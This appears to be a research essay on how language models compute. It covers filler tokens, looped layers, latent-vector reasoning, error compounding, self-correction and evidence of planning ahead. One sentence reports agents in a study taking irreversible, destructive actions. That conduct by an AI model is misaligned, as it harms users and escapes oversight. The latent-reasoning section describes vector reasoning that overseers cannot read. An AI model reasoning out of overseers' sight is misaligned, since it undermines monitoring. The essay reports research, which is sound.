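Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler nearly doubled Gemini's score on three-hop questions, even though the numbers contain no information about topics such as Nobel Prizes. Repeating the question helped about as much. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), filler raised Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%.

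Filler tokens add positions, each with its own vector at every layer, and the model can process the question at all of them at the same time. They can't pass a result from the top of the network back to the bottom, because the tokens are the same whatever the model has worked out.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed how a model can use such positions. In their main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of items made of digits and must say whether any three add up to a multiple of ten in every digit. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 are both 10. When a row of dots follows the list, one dot can attend to 10 and 73 and store their sum, 83, while other dots add the other pairs. In the next layer, the model checks at each dot whether an item in the list completes the stored sum, as 27 does for 83. This takes a few layers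 however many dots there are.

A four-layer model with 34 million parameters solved lists of 12 items perfectly with dots. Without them it got 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps. But the model also needed examples with the pair sums written out in place of the dots, which made up half of its training examples. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots. In eight of nine runs, worked examples in which each step depended on earlier results didn't help either, because a model can't use dots to carry out steps that must be done in sequence.

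The theory matches this picture. Constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can still simulate a model given polynomially many dots, so it stays in TC0. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that such tokens can let the model compute everything in TC0. In their construction, each extra token stands for one gate or one wire of a circuit. The wire tokens copy the values of earlier gates in one layer, and the gate tokens combine them in the next, so two transformer layers compute one level of the circuit.

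At least when each input length may have its own weights, constant-precision transformers can solve everything in AC0 with polynomially many pause tokens, but not without them. This is because a circuit of some fixed polynomial size, say $n^k$, can simulate the model without pause tokens, and some problems in AC0 need more gates than that. At logarithmic precision, pause tokens let transformers solve everything in TC0. Nobody has proved that they can't do this without pause tokens, because the known lower bounds for TC0 are too weak.

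Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, showed that padded transformers with idealised attention can solve every problem in TC0 using one set of weights for all input lengths. The result doesn't depend much on design choices such as the type of attention. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that with enough padding, the class of problems a transformer can solve depends on its numerical precision and depth. Softmax and hard attention give the same classes, and so do narrow and wide vectors, provided each position has enough bits to tell it apart from the others.

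Filler may also help because every token after a question can attend to all of it, whereas the causal mask allows only the last token of the question itself to do so. London and Kanade tested this by training two-layer transformers on parity. With the mask and no extra tokens, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Removing the mask kept it nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and pause tokens did better still. (None of the models learned the task without extra training signals about intermediate results.) The same effect probably explains why repeating a question helps, since every token of the second copy can attend to the whole of the first.

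Large models used to get nothing from filler, and Pfau and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit. Some recent ones do, with no special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open models, with these results without and then with filler:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
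| Find a letter in a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers and the alphabet all worked as filler. Scrambled sequences worked less well, and filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected if the filler positions need to attend to the question. Qwen 3, a model of comparable size, gained only a little on the letter task and nothing on addition.

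The researchers then looked for the missing steps inside the network by applying the model's output stage to vectors from the middle layers, to see which token each vector was closest to. When DeepSeek added two facts, the first fact tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, often both facts appeared but the sum did not.

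To test whether the answer depended on these vectors, the researchers swapped the keys and values at the dots between pairs of questions. On the equations, the other question's answer rose from 236th to 15th place in the model's ranking. The model gave that answer in only 6.4% of cases, so the dots influence the result but don't fully determine it.

The extra parallel work from the dots seems to help with a chain of equations by letting the model make better use of the depth it already has. A chain of four steps fits comfortably within DeepSeek's 60 or so layers, and the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order with or without the dots. The dots wouldn't help with a chain too long for the layers.

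The output shows only a row of dots and an answer. Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values from the hidden vectors in 82–94% of correct answers, using another language model to interpret the candidates. Each of their tasks had an intermediate value that could be expressed as a single number or name, and a plan or an intention would be harder to find.

### Running the same layers again

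Looped transformers, such as those that Merrill and Sabharwal studied in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, gain depth by repeating a block of layers before they write a token:

$$h_{r+1}=F_\theta(h_r),\qquad r=0,\dots,R-1,$$

where $h_r$ is the hidden state, $F_\theta$ the shared block and $R$ the number of loops.

Looping through the layers lets a transformer do more serial computation, which adding dots does not. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a padded transformer with about $(\log n)^d$ loops solves exactly the problems in TC$^d$, the class for circuits with majority gates whose depth grows as $(\log n)^d$. With $d=1$, this includes evaluating nested formulas. Together, the classes for all $d$ make up NC, the problems that computers can solve very quickly in parallel. A transformer that writes out a chain of polynomial length can solve the problems in P, which most theorists believe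 is larger than NC.

In practice, the gains from looping layers are uneven. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), describes a comparison by Saunshi and colleagues between a model that runs 12 layers twice and one that has 24 different layers, both trained on the same amount of text. The looped model did better on mathematical word problems (34.3% against 29.3%) but was worse at predicting text. A model with four layers run six times did worse than the 24-layer model on mathematics too.

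Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters and a looped block of four layers, can change its number of loops after training:

| Loops | HellaSwag accuracy | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58.5% | 726 |
| 16 | 64.7% | 380 |
| 32 | 65.2% | 201 |

The last doubling nearly halves the speed and gains half a percentage point. The slowdown can be much smaller on a phone. Running each of a small model's 30 layers twice in a row raised its time on an iPhone from 15.6 to 16.0 milliseconds. A model with 60 different layers took 29.0 milliseconds, probably because the phone had to fetch twice as many weights from memory. Repeating the layers raised the small model's average score on commonsense questions by 0.7 percentage points.

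Some looped models learn when to stop, so easy tokens take fewer loops. This saves time only if the software actually stops. The released version of one such model, Ouro, picks an early prediction but still runs all the remaining loops.

A model that can do more computation per token needs to write less down. The block in Huginn, a looped model, performs 32 layers of work before each token at eight loops and 128 at 32 loops. The output is ordinary words either way, and a reader can't tell from the text which setting produced it.

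### Reasoning in vectors

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes words from the intermediate steps altogether. As *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains, Coconut skips the choice of a token and uses the network's final vector itself as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the loop as

$$h_t=F_\theta\big(E(x),e_{1:t}\big)_{\text{last}},\qquad e_{t+1}=g(h_t),$$

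where $E(x)$ is the embedded prompt, $h_t$ the final vector at the last position, $e_{t+1}$ the next input and $g$ either a learned function or one that changes nothing. After $K$ such steps the model goes back to writing tokens.

Feeding the final vector back into the bottom of the network can pass along much more information than feeding back a token. In Gemma 3 1B, the vector has 1,152 numbers, or 18,432 bits at 16 bits each, while a token from its vocabulary carries at most 18 bits. The vector can therefore represent several possible next steps at once, rather than just one. But the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites a proof of a tradeoff, in which high certainty helps a latent reasoner carry out steps precisely but hinders it from exploring.

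Vectors can save time if one vector replaces several written tokens. The model still has to compute them one after another, and training it to produce them is harder than training it to write tokens, because worked examples don't include the correct vectors. Coconut therefore starts training with written steps and gradually replaces them with vectors. A 2025 successor, CODI, trains the model's hidden states to match those that written steps produce.

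A model trained this way might not use its vectors as a scratchpad, just as a model might not use the steps it writes down. *The Weight of Silence* studies latent reasoning in chess and argues that the trained weights matter more than the scratchpad.

*Ulterior Motives* (2026) points out that these vectors have no inherent meaning as text, so a person can't check the reasoning by reading it. Tools like the one Brauer and colleagues used on dots might recover some of the reasoning, but training that rewards the vectors only for being useful does nothing to keep them close to words.

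Several later designs give up less readability. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes HybridCoT, which alternates vectors with readable text, and "soft thinking", which feeds back a weighted mixture of token embeddings, much as LIFT does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect such mixtures to stay interpretable because a person can list the tokens in them. SwiReasoning, described in *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026), needs no extra training and switches between written and latent reasoning depending on how uncertain the model is.

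*Thinking Without Words* proposes a different compromise, in which the model reasons in abstract tokens. These are discrete, like words, but people can't read them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing written reasoning by rewording the steps without changing their meaning and checking whether the model's accuracy falls. If it does, the model may have been relying on something other than what the words mean to us. Nobody can run this test on abstract tokens, because rewording them would require knowing what they mean.

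## Do errors accumulate when a model builds on its own output?

A model that reads its own text back also reads its own mistakes. The deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, argued that autoregressive language models are doomed because their errors compound. Suppose each new token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

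$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n.$$

With $e=0.01$, this is about 37% at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000. LeCun's slide called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is right, but the result depends heavily on $e$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps a model can take before its success rate falls to $s$:

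$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}.$$

The formula gives a 50% success rate at 69 steps if the error rate per step is 1%, at 693 steps if it is 0.1%, and at 6,931 steps if it is 0.01%. So even if the formula holds, it sets no fixed limit on length, and small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer tasks.

The formula holds only if errors are independent and nothing repairs them. LeCun has said that independence is a strong assumption, in a 2024 interview that Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

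### Errors that cluster

Suppose one answer in ten is on a topic where the model is unreliable, with a 10% chance of error at every token, while the other nine contain no errors. The average error rate per token is still 1%, but at least 90% of answers are correct, however long they are.

Real failures cluster in a similar way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, normally gives a model six attempts at each of its software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, released in 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed all six times on only about one task in 64. Its failures therefore depended much more on the task than on a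 chance error at some token.

Tokens also differ in how much damage a mistake can do. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose separate error rates for $k$ key tokens, such as a factual claim or a step in an argument, and for the rest:

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. If only those tokens could go wrong, each with a 1% chance, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 40% of the time. That probability would still decay exponentially with length, falling to 0.01% at 10,000 tokens. To avoid this, the number of tokens that could go wrong, $k$, has to grow more slowly than the text. They think it does, because even a long argument may depend on a limited number of decisions, but they acknowledge that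 they haven't fitted their model to data.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Errors that depend on one another can also make a model do worse than LeCun's formula predicts. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found an early example in ChatGPT and GPT-4. They asked 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", and when that answer was wrong, they went on to justify it. GPT-4 said 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but when asked separately, it said 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

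Overall, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false justifications when it saw them in a new conversation, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. In these cases the models had the knowledge to reject a claim but made it anyway, apparently to stay consistent with what they had already written. (Their accuracy, 40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4, is harder to interpret. Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a habit of saying "No" to questions about primes would have been enough to fail all of them.)

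Sinha and colleagues measured the effect of past mistakes more directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn the model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total, without writing out any steps. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns.

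A wrong total makes every later total wrong, so the researchers also scored each addition separately, counting it as correct if the model had added the right number to its own previous total. This score also fell over time. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and tested the model at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Models did worse as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less affected. A model trained to continue text plausibly may continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

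Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the models less likely to just continue the context. They also noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. The models may therefore have avoided the problem by not building on those answers, rather than by finding and correcting the mistakes in them.

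In a simpler task, a model almost never made a counting error by itself, but it did not correct one inserted into its text without help. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, process 400 records and number each one. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the number in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. When Serval put an accurate reminder of the count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

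### What models repair by re-reading

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests testing LeCun's formula against one in which a text that has gone wrong can recover. If it recovers with probability $r$ at each step, the chance of being on track after many steps settles at

$$\frac{r}{e+r}.$$

With $e=0.01$ and $r=0.1$, this is 91%, however long the text. Setting $r=0$ gives LeCun's formula. A model that allows for corrections suits reasoning that leads to a final answer, where a corrected mistake does no harm, but not a text in which every line has to be right.

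Miranda reports no measurements, but other researchers have studied recovery by inserting mistakes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning that had led Gemma-2-9B to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The final answer was wrong in 4% of cases on GSM8K's school mathematics, 22% on MMLU's exam questions and 41% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The 41% figure is probably too high, since human annotators found fewer wrong answers in a sample. Early mistakes did more damage than late ones. A small model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was less affected and gave wrong answers in 17% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard.

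These models often recover, though less often on hard problems. It is less clear whether they notice the mistake. A language model judged the recoveries, and the share it classified as silently ignoring the corrupted step ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B corrected inserted errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" during its reasoning on 43% of GSM8K problems and 82% of harder ones from MATH. Models distilled from R1 did so on fewer than 6% of GSM8K problems, but in 55–78% of cases they finished their reasoning with the wrong result and still gave the right answer.

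Inserted errors are probably easier to repair than natural ones, because researchers usually put them into problems that the model can already solve. When Phan and colleagues inserted nothing, the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter R1 model ended in a wrong result on 17.5% of GSM8K problems, and its final answer put this right on only 1.9%. (Those figures leave out any mistakes that the model had already corrected while reasoning.)

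Training can make checking and backtracking more common. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compares two small models trained by reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B 30%, a difference the paper links to behaviors such as verifying a solution and backtracking. But *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that models without this kind of training also correct inserted errors, sometimes with phrases like "Wait a minute", so reinforcement learning may be strengthening an existing ability.

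A phrase like that doesn't guarantee a correction. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most of what reasoning models write after reaching a first answer confirms that answer. Asking for more checking doesn't reliably help either. When Sinha and colleagues told models to re-check their running totals, Gemma models improved at first but ran out of context sooner, while Qwen3's reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

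The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 27% of its own errors and a much stronger model only 17%. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make deeper errors. The stronger model got only 6% of the problems wrong, and those were probably the hardest, so the two rates don't show that self-correction gets worse as models improve.

### What outside checks add

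A reliable test lets a model retry until its answer is correct, even if the model never detects its own mistakes. Under LeCun's formula, with a 1% error rate and an answer of 1,000 tokens, a model needs an average of about 23,000 attempts, or 23 million tokens, if the test can judge only the finished answer. If the test can check every block of 100 tokens, the model needs an average of 2.7 attempts per block and about 2,700 tokens in all. With block-by-block checking, the total grows in proportion to the length of the answer.

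Programming tools can give a model external feedback on its errors. A compiler rejects invalid code, a test suite shows which functions fail, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each step. The agent software adds the result to the context, so the model can use it in its next attempt. The result also contains new information, which the model's own assessment of its work does not.

METR measures what models can do with such tools. Its 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put this at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. METR updated its estimates in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If one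 of those tasks took 100,000 tokens, a 50% success rate would allow only one unrepaired fatal error per 144,000 tokens.

That is hard to reconcile with LeCun's example of 1%, but it measures the model together with its tools, so we can't tell how much of the reliability comes from re-reading. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

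Tests are less useful when the mistake is a bad plan. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) studied agent runs of 20 to 200 steps and found that most failures began with a reasoning or planning error, which current models could not reliably locate. A failing test shows that something is wrong, but the cause may be a decision made a hundred steps earlier. Some of the agents also took irreversible, destructive actions. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from early wrong decisions, but agents that compared the likely results of several actions before choosing did recover.

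Repeated sampling can reduce errors without a test to check the answers. The model answers the same question several times, and the program takes a vote by choosing the most common answer. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K from this method. It works when mistakes differ from sample to sample, but if the model has learned a false fact, most samples will repeat it. On Sinha and colleagues' running totals, voting helped only slightly, and much less than letting the model write out its reasoning.

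### When the answer comes before its reasons

One-way generation is a handicap when an early token depends on work the model has not yet done. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had to choose "Yes" or "No" in a single pass, although finding a route between cities takes several steps. When they asked the models to think step by step first, the models made no errors on the senator questions, and their error rates fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights.

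The order in which a model writes things can matter even when it isn't answering a question. Suppose we ask a model to pick two large prime numbers at random and write their product, followed by the primes. If it picks the primes first, it only has to multiply them. If it writes the product before choosing the primes, it must factor a huge number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer. Designing a puzzle before its solution causes the same kind of trouble.

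A private draft removes this handicap, because the model can work in whatever order suits the problem and then write the result in the order the user wants. The draft doesn't help when an application requires an immediate answer, or when the software deletes the draft while the model still needs it, as in the hangman tests.

A common type of text diffusion model instead starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at each pass, using the text on both sides. It could work out the factors of a number near the end of its answer and fill in the opening "Yes" or "No" last. However, many of these models never change a token once they have filled it in, so they can get stuck with an early mistake too. Others can blank out a token and try again, but they still have to recognise which tokens are doubtful.

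Filling several blanks at once also creates a new kind of error. If a sentence could name Los Angeles or New York, a model that picks both words of the name in the same pass may write "Los York", because its choice of each word doesn't depend on the other. Using fewer passes also reduces serial computation. If a 32-layer model writes 100 tokens in ten passes instead of 100, its longest chain of computation falls from 3,200 layers to 320.

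The system LeCun proposes would predict the consequences of possible actions and search for a sequence that best meets its objectives, so it could reject a bad plan before acting on it. Its errors would come from wrong predictions, badly chosen objectives or a search that misses better plans.

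## Does a model prepare for words it has not yet written?

A model has to write its words in order, but it can start working out a later word before it writes an earlier one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example "Someone who handles financial records is". The next token should be "an" rather than "a" only because the word after it will probably be "accountant". A model that reliably writes "an" here must already have done some of the work of finding "accountant". Ordinary next-token training can teach this, because the later word affects which next token is right.

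Training can also teach preparation that has no bearing on the next token. When a model trains on a text, its prediction at position 50 draws on vectors from position 20. If the prediction is poor, the training algorithm traces the error back through those vectors and adjusts the weights that produced them. Write $\theta_i$ for the copy of the weights that position $i$ uses, and $\ell_j$ for the penalty at position $j$. All the copies are identical, so the gradient, which tells the algorithm how to adjust them, is a sum over pairs of positions:

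$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve the prediction at position $i$, and those with $j>i$ make that position's vectors more useful to later positions. Later positions can still read these vectors through the key-value cache when the model generates text.

### Preparation or by-product?

A vector computed at position 20 may help at position 50 for either of two reasons, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In pre-caching, training leads the model to compute features that help with later tokens but not with the next one. With breadcrumbs, the features that help most with the next token happen to help later too. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" transformers, leaving out of the gradient the effect of the computation at each position $i$ on the loss at later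 positions $j>i$. A myopic model can still read its earlier vectors, but training doesn't adjust those vectors to help at later positions.

They started with a task that rewards preparation. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a random bit $z_n$, and has to output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)x_n.$$

When the bit is 0, the answer is the current number. When it is 1, the model needs the sines of the previous ten numbers, which is a lot for a small network to compute at once. It can spread out the work by computing each sine as soon as the number arrives. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to do this, even when the bit was 1 only 1% of the time and about 90% of the sines went unused. Their error was at most 0.096, compared with 1.26 for always answering 0. The myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26.

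The difference was much smaller in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on real text:

| Model | Average penalty per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Sees only the current token | 5.33 |

Seeing the earlier text lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets 94% of that benefit without any pre-caching. At this size, breadcrumbs explain most of what later positions gain from earlier ones. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. That is tiny by current standards, and the training texts were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment couldn't show preparation for a later paragraph.

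Pre-caching probably also explains how some models use filler tokens. Predicting the next dot in a row of dots takes almost no work, so a model can learn to compute anything useful there only from errors at later tokens. Wu and colleagues found evidence of this in a multiplication task.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming verse is convenient for studying planning because the rhyme a line must end on is known from the start. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic, the researchers had guessed that Claude was writing word by word without much forethought.

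To find out, the researchers built a substitute for part of the network from 30 million units called features, many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them.

The researchers then changed these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added "green", it could end the line in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same change at any other token didn't affect the last word. The features also influenced the words before the last one. "Rabbit" promoted features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable early in the line.

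In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with an added word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". (One of the published successes for "rabbit" actually ends in "hare".)

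This is good evidence that the model can write towards a word that is active at the line break. It is weaker evidence of how often the model chooses such a word by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are successes.

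### Looking back instead of planning ahead

A model could also rhyme without planning. It could write most of the line and look back at the word it has to rhyme with only when the line is about to end. So researchers look for both an internal state that causes the later word (forward planning) and an effect of that state on the words leading up to it (backward planning).

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model towards a different rhyme, they averaged its internal vectors over first lines with each of two rhymes, then added a multiple of the difference between the averages at the end of a new first line. This usually changed the rhyme, and often the words leading up to it. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "light", it wrote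 "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line had made that rhyme more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence of preparation in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Steering the largest towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for its normal rhymes. But the model didn't seem to write the rest of the line to fit the new rhyme, because the steered model was no more likely to produce that rhyme after the line it had written under steering than after its original line. In most couplets, features for the end of a line became active late in the second line and led the model to look back at the first line for the sound.

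Steering at the last word of the first line may only change the information the model later attends to at that word. Steering at the line break, which comes afterward, is a better test of whether the model has carried a plan forward. In experiments by Maar and colleagues, steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, confirmed this for Gemma 3 27B with another method. They ran a model on two first lines with different rhymes and copied a vector from one run into the other. Copying the vector at the line break switched the rhyme in up to 63% of cases, though the margin of error is wide (48% to 78%) because they used only five pairs of lines. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same copying had almost no effect. Yet a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal vectors, could predict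 the coming rhyme from the line break in those models too, so the information was present there but not used there.

These results are consistent with each other if most open models plan only a few words ahead. In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme forward mainly affect words near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen sometimes activates a feature for "night" just before writing "in the night". Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B, however, can evidently use a rhyme from the line break onwards. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B.

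Planning one word ahead is more common. On sentences like the one about the accountant, the smallest Qwen models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. Suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. Strengthening such features helped the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Models that fail at this kind of task may still represent the later word. In a similar test, some wrote "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

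### Predicting the whole answer from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for plans for an entire response. They trained probes on a model's internal vectors at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted, better than chance, how long the response would be, how many steps a solution would take, which animal a story would feature, which option the model would choose after explaining its reasons, and whether its answer would be correct. The probes also worked to some extent on new datasets. Accuracy in predicting a story's animal fell in the middle of the response and rose again towards the point where the animal appeared.

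Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe can predict a model's later output even if the model has no plan. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task needs no planning. Similarly, hard mathematics problems take more steps, so a probe that detects difficulty will predict the length of a solution. Dong and colleagues also had the models always choose the most probable token, which makes the response a fixed function of the prompt. Their results show that some properties of the response are easy to predict early, but not that the model uses this information to organise what it writes.

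There is causal evidence that models prepare for the noun in a short answer before they write it. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models at the question mark towards one noun instead of another, such as "heart" instead of "eye". In every model, this changed both the answer and the article before it, in this case from "an" to "a".

In ordinary text, though, upcoming words are much harder to predict from a model's internal vectors. Ma and Rui found that probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. The probes did far better in couplets, where the rhyme was also about eight tokens away. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast between two tasks. In a grammar task, internal activity carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while in a path-finding task it carried information about tokens much further ahead.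 How far ahead a model prepares therefore seems to depend on how much the task constrains what comes later.

### A path that next-token training fails to find

Some tasks require planning that training doesn't teach. Suppose a prompt lists the one-way links 1→14, 5→12, 8→3, 5→9, 12→8 and 9→1, and asks for the path from 5 to 3. The answer is 5, 12, 8, 3. The only choice is at the first step, between 12 and 9. Working backwards from 3 involves no choices, because only 8 leads to 3, only 12 leads to 8, and only 5 leads to 12.

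Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained models on 200,000 puzzles of this kind, each with several separate paths leaving the starting point. The models were transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and the recurrent model Mamba. They fitted their training examples perfectly, but on new puzzles they did no better than choosing a path at random. They were right about half the time with two paths and about a fifth of the time with five.

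The cause is teacher forcing, the practice of giving the model the correct answer so far at each step of next-token training. To predict 8, the model sees 5 and 12 and only has to find the link that starts with 12. This shortcut works for every node after the first choice, so the model quickly learns it and then learns nothing more from those nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

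The first choice is the only remaining training signal for working backwards. If the model has to combine four lookups and there are ten candidate rules for each, only one of the 10,000 combinations may give the right node. Getting three lookups right and one wrong would then earn no more credit than getting all four wrong.

The model goes wrong at its first real decision and then makes almost no mistakes, so LeCun's compounding errors don't explain the failure. When given a random first node, it followed that path nearly perfectly in most settings, whether or not the path led to the goal. A checker could still find the right path by making the model try several starting nodes, but then the checker would be doing the search.

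Two changes to training support this explanation. In one, Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. In the other, they replaced the answer in the model's input with meaningless tokens, so that the shortcut no longer worked. Models trained this way solved some of the easier puzzles, learning the nodes closest to the goal first. On most puzzles, however, they couldn't fit even the training data.

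They conjectured, but did not test, that the same failure affects more complex work such as writing stories, where an author may need to settle the backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the conjecture is unfounded or at least very limited. Small transformers learned the task from ordinary next-token training when he hid or scrambled some of the earlier answer tokens. The model then sometimes had to trace two or three links to predict a node, which gave it easier versions of the full problem to learn from. The task also became learnable when he kept the links of each path in order within the mixed-up list. His methods worked less well as the puzzles grew, but the original failure evidently depends on details of the task. Natural text is much more varied and offers many problems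 of intermediate difficulty.

### Training on several tokens at once

A more general remedy is multi-token prediction. The model gets extra output layers and has to predict the next $k$ tokens from each position $t$, with the penalty

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log P_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

where $P_m$ comes from the output layer for the token $m$ places ahead. DeepSeek-V3 used a version of this method.

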